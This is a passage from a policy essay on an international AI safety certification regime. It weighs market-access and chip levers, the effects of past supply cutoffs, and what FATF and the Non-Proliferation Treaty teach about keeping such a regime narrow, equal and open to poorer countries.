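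Regulators can still control sales by ordering app stores, cloud providers and payment companies to stop dealing with an uncertified developer. Most businesses will obey because they have assets to lose, but attackers will not. A market-access condition therefore does little to keep a dangerous model away from a terrorist inside a member country. It works mainly by changing what developers decide to build and publish.

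Safety conditions for market access should cover more than the models a company sells in that market. Suppose a company sells a certified model in Japan and publishes the weights of an uncertified, more dangerous one from an office in a non-member country. A rule limited to products sold in Japan would not cover the second model. Japan could instead make access depend on the company's releases everywhere, so that the company would lose access to the Japanese market if it published the weights. This extends Japanese law to conduct abroad, which needs a strong justification, and the risk of a pandemic is one of the few risks that could justify it.

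### If the two leading powers stay outside

The members of the ozone agreement had both the customers and most of the factories. An AI agreement without the United States and China would have customers but few of the leading laboratories. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at about 5%, with all other countries sharing the remaining 5%.

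Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically unacceptable to both the United States and China at present. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home if it wishes, while China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. Certifying countries partly meets China's objection, because Chinese officials would examine Chinese models. But the United States would then have to trust those officials, a problem Wagman's pact is meant to get around.

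Trager thinks both powers would probably join, especially if their trading partners signed first. Rival alliances may make that harder. AI Central's *Tug-of-War* describes two that had formed by August 2026. Pax Silica, a US-led group of 24 members, deals with chips, minerals and other physical supplies. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has 29 founding members, deals with standards and regulation. Only Kazakhstan belonged to both. Trager counts German and Dutch equipment among the sources of pressure, but both countries have joined Pax Silica and are unlikely to withhold that equipment from the United States.

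Middle powers would also suffer from their own ban. If they shut out every American and Chinese model, they would have to rely on weaker domestic ones and might lose the best tools for defending their computers. They would be better off if either the United States or China accepted the rule. Lee's *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI* reports that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. With a gap that small, a buyer can refuse one without losing much, so the middle powers could promise their business to whichever side submits to the audit first.

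Price complicates this plan. AI Central reports that leading Chinese models cost 60–90% less than the top American ones for the same amount of text. McFaul argues in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that developing countries will ignore American warnings if Chinese companies sell cheaper models and the United States offers no alternative. Poorer members would have good reason to leave unless the plan also provided affordable certified models.

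### What happened when access stopped

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) reports that the American order against Anthropic's newest models kept them offline for 18 days. The order was an unplanned test of withholding AI, and customers turned to other developers. AI Central reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to the Chinese developer DeepSeek during the ban and expected to save millions of dollars. On OpenRouter, which gives companies access to many different models, the Chinese share of American firms' usage rose from about 11% before February to over 30% in a typical week, with a peak of 46%.

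The rise began before the order, and low prices explain at least some of it. OpenRouter's customers can also switch suppliers unusually easily, so the figures probably overstate how much the wider market moved. Still, the order shows that cutting off a supplier can drive users to one with fewer safeguards.

The way the restriction ended was also a problem. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) note in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the government lifted it through informal negotiations. Other developers could not learn from the episode how to avoid a similar restriction or get one lifted. A country that loses certification should know in advance which changes will restore its access, as Mexico did.

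Chip limits have a longer record, and outsiders have found ways around them as well. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* notes that within a year of tighter American controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. The controls may still have slowed China down, because a few phone chips do not replace the huge numbers of faster chips that a frontier laboratory needs. But the controls also gave China a reason to build its own chip industry, which will weaken later threats to withhold chips.

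### Narrower levers

Members can choose measures that stay closer to the risk. Each one leaves gaps, and some would cost members more than the outsider.

| Lever | Whom it can influence | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling or hosting uncertified covered models | Developers with customers in member countries | Private downloads | Users lose a model if its developer leaves |
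| Market access that depends on a developer's releases worldwide | Companies that sell in one country and publish weights in another | Developers with few foreign customers | Disputes over regulating conduct abroad |
| Certified models only in public purchasing | Suppliers to governments | Private buyers | Less choice and higher prices for ministries |
| Refusal to rent large amounts of computing power | Outsiders that train on members' servers | Countries with their own data centres | Cloud companies must check their customers |
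| Refusal to sell chips and chipmaking machines | Countries without their own supply | Stockpiles and substitutes | Lost sales, harm to peaceful users, charges of technology denial |
| Freeze on new models from an uncertified country | Developers that want to keep growing | Models already on sale | Customers wait for improvements |

The ban on selling or hosting fits the sample rule best because it applies to exactly the models the rule covers. Public purchasing is the easiest place to start, since a government can set conditions for its own suppliers without anyone else's agreement. Several governments buying together could persuade a developer to accept the audit before any of them passed a wider law.

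The idea for the freeze comes from the Mexican case. Existing certified models would stay on sale while the exporting country corrected its oversight, so hospitals and power companies would not suddenly lose a tool. Pressure on that country would build gradually, though faster than in aviation, because an AI model becomes outdated in months.

Refusing to rent computing power does more than a sales ban because it can stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it. Cloud companies would have to know who their large customers are and roughly what they are doing. This would be a serious intrusion on customers' privacy, though setting the threshold for computing use high enough to exclude ordinary businesses would limit it. Withholding chips is blunter because the same chips run medical research and weather forecasts. Members should therefore withhold them only from countries that knowingly shelter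 developers of models that fail the audit, and should state the condition for lifting the restriction when they impose it.

None of these measures would influence a small open-weight developer with no customers abroad, but the free evaluations that Caputo and colleagues propose might. At 20 million dollars each, 50 audits a year would cost members a billion dollars, a third of what the rule cost one country in the example at the start of this section.

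## Keeping the regime narrow and open after adoption

A rule that is narrow when governments adopt it can widen later, as officials find new uses for its powers. It can also stay narrow but reserve its benefits for the countries that were ahead at the start. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, began with drug money and now covers far more. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has stayed narrow, but many of its members complain that it gives a few countries privileges that the other members have given up.

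### From drug money to fraud

The G7 leaders created FATF in July 1989 to keep drug money out of the banks. Its 16 members agreed on 40 recommendations for national law within a year, according to FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019). In 1996 it extended its work to the proceeds of all serious crimes, according to *FATF*, a page by Belgium's financial intelligence unit, CTIF-CFI. It added terrorist finance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012. The Congressional Research Service (2012) reports that FATF also expanded its work after the global financial crisis, because criminals can more easily abuse a financial system in distress. In October 2026, FATF made fraud and scam compounds a global priority, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

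Each addition had a decent reason. Terrorists use the same banks as drug dealers, so the same identity checks can catch both. But once a body has standards, inspectors and a penalty, adding a subject is much easier than founding a new body. In 2004, members renewed FATF's mandate for a record eight years, and BFSB's *FATF Renews Mandate* (2004) reports that they gave its expanded remit as one reason.

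GCSP regards this kind of growth as the normal way to build a regime for a new technology, though it also endorses confining AI thresholds to four extreme risks. FATF's history suggests that it is hard to let a regime grow this way and still keep it narrow. A body that tested whether AI models could help with biological weapons would already have auditors and legal access to laboratories, so a government that also wanted it to check models for political bias would only have to propose one more test.

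### Better laws, uncertain results

FATF (2022) reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations in their laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, which is impressive for standards that are not a treaty. The results in practice were much weaker. Although 52% of assessed jurisdictions had adequate laws for identifying the real owners of companies, only 9% applied them effectively. Of 120 assessed countries, 97% had low or moderate ratings for preventing money laundering and terrorist finance in the private sector. FATF criticised countries for a "tick box" approach and acknowledged that they recover only a tiny fraction of criminal proceeds. In 2011 the UN's drugs and crime office put the share of illicit money that authorities seize or freeze at probably around 0.2%.

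FATF may have reduced crime, but its compliance figures cannot establish that it did, because they do not show how much crime there would have been without it. Deterred crimes leave no record, and criminals do not report their income.

The same problem would arise with the sample rule, because the number of countries that require an audit would be a poor measure of whether the audits stop attackers. A more useful measure would be the share of certified models that still gave serious help with a listed attack when independent testers tried to get it.

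### What a listing costs

FATF's main penalty is publicity. Three times a year it updates a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to correct serious weaknesses, and a blacklist of countries that are not cooperating. Grey-listing imposes no formal restrictions, but banks and investors may avoid a listed country to save themselves trouble.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, estimated the effect from data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. To control for other influences on capital flows, such as American interest rates and a country's credit rating, they used lasso, a technique that selects the most useful predictors from a long list. On average, a listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP. Both flows and GDP were quarterly, so a country with an annual output of 100 billion dollars would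 lose about 1.9 billion dollars of inflows in a quarter.

That estimate is probably at the high end. Several earlier studies found little or no effect. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) found a fall of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or 325 to 650 million dollars for the same country. They tried to separate the effect of the listing itself from changes banks had already made during the evaluation, which may explain part of the difference. They also found that countries recovered only 40–70% of the loss after leaving the list, and that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies. They caution that their results do not show whether listing reduces money laundering.

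Even the lower estimate is large enough to make a finance minister act, and the pressure is the same whatever rule the country has broken. A country that changes its laws on drug money to escape the list will change its laws on fraud for the same reason. The stronger an AI regime's penalty, the more its members need a firm limit on what they can use that penalty for.

### Charities and the excuse of compliance

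FATF recommends that countries protect charities from terrorists who might use them to raise or move money. Some governments have used this recommendation against charities they dislike. FATF's *High-Level Synopsis of the Stocktake of the Unintended Consequences* (2021) describes intrusive supervision, restrictions on funding and bank accounts, and forced closures, which countries have justified, mistakenly or intentionally, as "FATF compliance". *Good Intentions*, from the British security think tank RUSI, also describes states that restrict civil society under the pretence of fighting illicit finance.

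FATF's inspectors did not consistently assess whether a country's measures disrupted legitimate charities, so a government could improve its rating with a harsh law without being penalised for the harm. FATF narrowed the recommendation in 2016. It amended it again in November 2023 because countries were still applying disproportionate measures, according to FATF's *Non-profit organisations*.

Banks close some accounts for reasons other than FATF's rules. FATF's synopsis attributes banks' withdrawal from whole groups of customers mainly to low profits, although compliance costs can reduce those profits.

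A government could misuse the sample rule in a similar way, for example by closing a university's open-weight project and telling critics that the AI agreement required it. The agreement should therefore state the most it requires as well as the least. If the agreement says that models below the screening score need no audit, a government can still restrict those models, but it has to defend the decision as its own.

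### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and all members agree to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for it. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

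In 1974, India, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Members agree on which exports need controls, and since 1992 they have generally required buyers to accept international inspection of all their nuclear activities. In 2011 they added stricter conditions for equipment used to enrich uranium or to extract plutonium from spent fuel.

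Many developing countries object that they gave up weapons in exchange for technology that a group outside the treaty could then withhold. The Non-Aligned Movement, with about 120 members, has repeatedly complained at treaty conferences about undue restrictions on peaceful exports. Its members also point out that the five nuclear powers still have their weapons more than half a century later.

The suppliers reply that Article IV protects peaceful use only "in conformity with" the treaty's bans on spreading and acquiring weapons. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Controls on enrichment don't have to keep a country from having nuclear power. The United Arab Emirates promised in 2009 not to enrich uranium, bought four South Korean reactors, and now gets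 about a quarter of its electricity from them.

The reply is convincing about enrichment, but not about how the suppliers have applied their rules. In 2008, under American pressure, they exempted India from the requirement for full inspections. India had stayed outside the treaty and built weapons, yet it could now buy reactors and fuel, while members that had kept their promises still faced restrictions. The United States argued that the deal would bring more of India's reactors under inspection, which it did. But the deal also showed other countries that a country with a large market and a powerful backer could get the rules changed.

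The treaty may have succeeded despite its inequality. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s. A country without weapons may reasonably prefer an unequal treaty to a world with 25 nuclear powers. The same case would be harder to make for an AI agreement that froze the current ranking of countries, because frontier models have far more civilian uses than enriched uranium and an excluded country would lose much more.

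### What China asks for

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, says that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, as well as barriers through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", a clear reference to American chip controls. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 adds practical proposals, including shared computing infrastructure, open-source communities, common standards and help for the Global South, with the United Nations as the main channel.

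Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for the World Internet Conference and not for the Chinese government, similarly argue that controls on technology have not stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. They also think the rivalry makes countries less willing to cooperate on safety.

A narrow regime could meet several of China's requests. The sample rule lets any country build a frontier model and applies the same test to every release, though the rule would not by itself end the chip controls. China's initiative also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs, which points towards a much wider regime. A government could use those words to object to a foreign chatbot's answers about its leaders. China is not completely open either, since it has approved no American models for its own market.

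### India and other countries outside the lead

India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered the treaty discriminatory. On AI, it has mainly asked for access. At the Paris summit of February 2025, which India co-chaired, Narendra Modi said that governance also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, skills, data and money are scarcest. China and India signed the summit's non-binding statement, whose priorities included widening access to AI to reduce digital divides, but the United States and Britain did not. The declaration from the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, includes a voluntary charter on wider access to basic AI resources.

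The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that policy discussions in the Global South have tended to focus on the opportunities AI offers for development. It suggests that prominent international initiatives may neglect the benefits of AI because too few policymakers from these countries take part. If so, admitting more countries will change what the members want to discuss and put pressure on the regime to widen its scope.

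Separate but linked protocols on safety and access would ease that pressure, because members could expand the help they give without adding reasons to block a model.

### A closed list of harms

The simplest way to keep the regime's scope from widening is to list the harms it covers and let members extend the list only by a large majority. Even a very large majority may not be enough. FATF normally decides by consensus, yet its scope has widened several times because its members wanted the additions. About 170 other jurisdictions have committed to its standards without a seat of their own.

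The Non-Proliferation Treaty is much harder to change, and nobody has ever amended it. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member then on the board of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency. Suppliers still expanded export restrictions by agreeing on them in a separate group.

The majority required to add a harm to the agreement should also protect both the countries that lead in AI and those that do not. Suppose the agreement has 40 members, five of which host frontier laboratories, and adding a harm requires three-quarters of the votes, or 30. The five hosts would need support from 25 of the other 35 members, so the others are fairly safe. But those 35 could add job loss without any host's vote and then use it to exclude the hosts' models. Requiring at least three hosts to agree would prevent this without giving any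 one of them a veto.

Governments can evade a closed list of harms by stretching its terms, for example by calling a foreign news bot a "cyberattack" on public order. The sample rule's minimum of a million deaths or a trillion dollars of damage makes this difficult. Members could also form a side group with stricter conditions, as nuclear exporters did. The agreement should let other members challenge any of those conditions that address a listed harm.

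A closed list may also take too long to update when a new danger appears. Members could let a simple majority add a harm for one year, with the addition lapsing unless the larger majority confirmed it.

### Expiry dates

Both regimes began with time limits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so non-nuclear states could no longer demand more disarmament in return for each renewal. FATF worked under fixed terms for three decades until ministers made its mandate open-ended in April 2019. FATF (2019) explained that money laundering, terrorist finance and proliferation finance were enduring threats.

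That explanation is reasonable, but few serious threats disappear by a set date, so almost any regime could use it. An expiry date for the whole organisation is also a weak safeguard because members will rarely abolish useful work to get rid of one bad rule. A separate expiry date for each restriction would work better. Under the sample rule, each attack's listing could lapse after five years unless members voted to keep it based on new evidence. Members could still evade this by renewing the whole list in one vote, so the agreement should require a separate vote and published reasons for each item.

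Expiry dates are also risky because a country can end a necessary restriction by refusing to renew it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. If a restriction guards against attacks that could kill millions, members could require a majority vote to remove it when the scientific evidence for it has become stronger since the last vote.

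### Findings by a separate scientific panel

FATF writes the standards, organises the evaluations and publishes the lists. If a separate body had assessed FATF's effects, members might have learned sooner about the harm to charities. An AI regime could have scientists assess whether a harm is real. These scientists would not write the rules or run the audits, and their budget would not grow with the list of harms.

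The UN already has a candidate in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025 with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The panel can summarise evidence relevant to policy but cannot prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military uses. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026, so it might not accept the panel's findings as a reason to restrict a model.

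Nuclear inspection shows the value and limits of independent findings. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later, and subsequent searches confirmed the inspectors' finding.

Governments can also evade a panel's judgment before it reports, by choosing sympathetic members, asking a leading question or withholding data. An AI panel would be especially vulnerable because companies hold most of the evidence. The agreement should let the panel choose its own questions and see the audit results. It should also give negative findings consequences. For instance, if the panel twice found no good evidence for a listed harm, members could no longer block a model because of that harm.

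### Equal treatment of members' own firms

The Non-Proliferation Treaty fails this test by design. A cut-off date like the treaty's can look harmless in a draft AI rule. Suppose the sample rule exempted every model released before 2027. Companies with powerful models already on sale would avoid the audit, while later competitors would have to pay for it, even though an old model can help an attacker as much as a new one with the same abilities. Existing models could reasonably get a few extra months to comply, but not a permanent exemption.

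FATF does better, since its members undergo the same evaluations as everyone else. It has put some of them on the grey list, including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa. In 2016, evaluators gave the United States the lowest grade for the transparency of company ownership, but FATF never listed it. That grade alone does not trigger a listing, so this does not prove bias, but a small tax haven with secretive companies could find the outcome hard to accept. A new evaluation of the United States is due in December, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

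A member can use the same test for every model, as equal treatment requires, but audit its own firms less strictly. To make this harder, the regime could randomly select some certified models each year and have an auditor from another member retest them. Published results would show whether a country's auditors were more lenient towards domestic developers.

### Open membership and technical help

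FATF's reach extends to most of the world, but most countries have no vote in it. In 2022 it had 39 members, including two regional organisations, which together accounted for about 85% of world GDP. FATF expects members to be strategically important and to have an outsized effect on the global financial system, and a poor country can do little to meet those criteria. Other countries take part through nine regional bodies. In October 2026, Barbados, Namibia and Thailand attended a full meeting for the first time under a guest scheme, according to The Tribune's *First FATF plenary under UK Presidency to take place from October 28-30*.

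The Nuclear Suppliers Group admits members by consensus, so one country can keep another out. India applied in 2016, and China has been among the countries opposing India's entry. An AI regime should instead admit any country that meets published conditions within its own control, such as passing the required law and accepting spot checks.

Poorer countries will need help to meet the safety rules. FATF rated 84% of the outcomes it assessed in the least developed countries as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune, and it has now agreed to give low-capacity countries tailored assessments. RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026) argues that FATF's new campaign against fraud will succeed only if the countries where fraud originates have the means to act. Trager and colleagues would give states without frontier laboratories seats on the board of their proposed AI organisation,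 partly to keep governments from using the organisation for political ends outside its mandate.

Rich members can evade both promises. They can admit countries without giving them a real vote, and they can promise help without paying for it. A 2025 report by the UN Secretary-General on paying for AI training and infrastructure in poorer countries covers only voluntary financing. Making poorer members' duties depend on the promised help, as under the Montreal Protocol, would put more pressure on rich members to pay. It would also leave a gap in the regime's protection whenever the help was late, so members should send their own auditors until it arrives.

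### Shared access to safe systems

Article IV shows the weakness of a general promise to share technology. It does not say what a supplier must provide, to whom or by when, so a supplier can refuse almost any particular sale and still claim to respect it.

A more concrete model is the bank of low-enriched uranium that the IAEA stocked in Kazakhstan in 2019. It holds up to 90 tonnes, enough to run a large reactor for about three years. A country that complies with inspections can buy from it if a political dispute cuts off its usual supply, and does not have to give up its right to enrich uranium.

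An AI regime could keep certified models running in data centres in several member countries and guarantee continued access if the developer's government cut off exports. Under this arrangement, allies that lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 could have kept using them to defend their networks. The developer would need payment, and each additional data centre would give thieves another place to steal the model's parameters.

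Suppliers could evade the promise by sharing only obsolete models, so the agreement could require the shared model to be no more than, say, six months behind the best certified one on sale. Suppliers could also set a price that few countries could afford, so the agreement would have to fix the price or a formula for it. The duty to share should not cover a model that has failed the audit, since sharing it would spread the danger the regime exists to prevent.

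### Independent review of complaints

FATF introduced a procedure in 2025 for complaints that a country is misusing its standards against charities. *Mitigating the unintended consequences of the FATF Standards*, from MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe body that evaluates many European countries, lists countries, the IMF and the World Bank as able to raise such concerns, but not charities. Charities can send information to the teams that evaluate a country, but there is no procedure for telling them whether anyone used it. The evaluated government also learns who sent the information, which may deter a charity that fears closure. Under the nuclear export rules, suppliers tell one another in confidence about sales they have refused, and the buyer has no independent body to appeal to.

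Under the sample rule, developers whose models officials have refused and users who have lost access are the most likely to notice misuse. They should be able to complain directly and, where necessary, without the government learning their names. The reviewers should come from countries with no stake in the case and see the confidential test results. A regime could still defeat complaints by delaying them until the model was obsolete, so reviewers need a short deadline. If they missed a 60-day limit, for example, the certificate from another member's auditor could take effect automatically. In case the auditor overlooked a real threat, a government should be able to keep the model blocked by showing the reviewers a specific test that the model failed.
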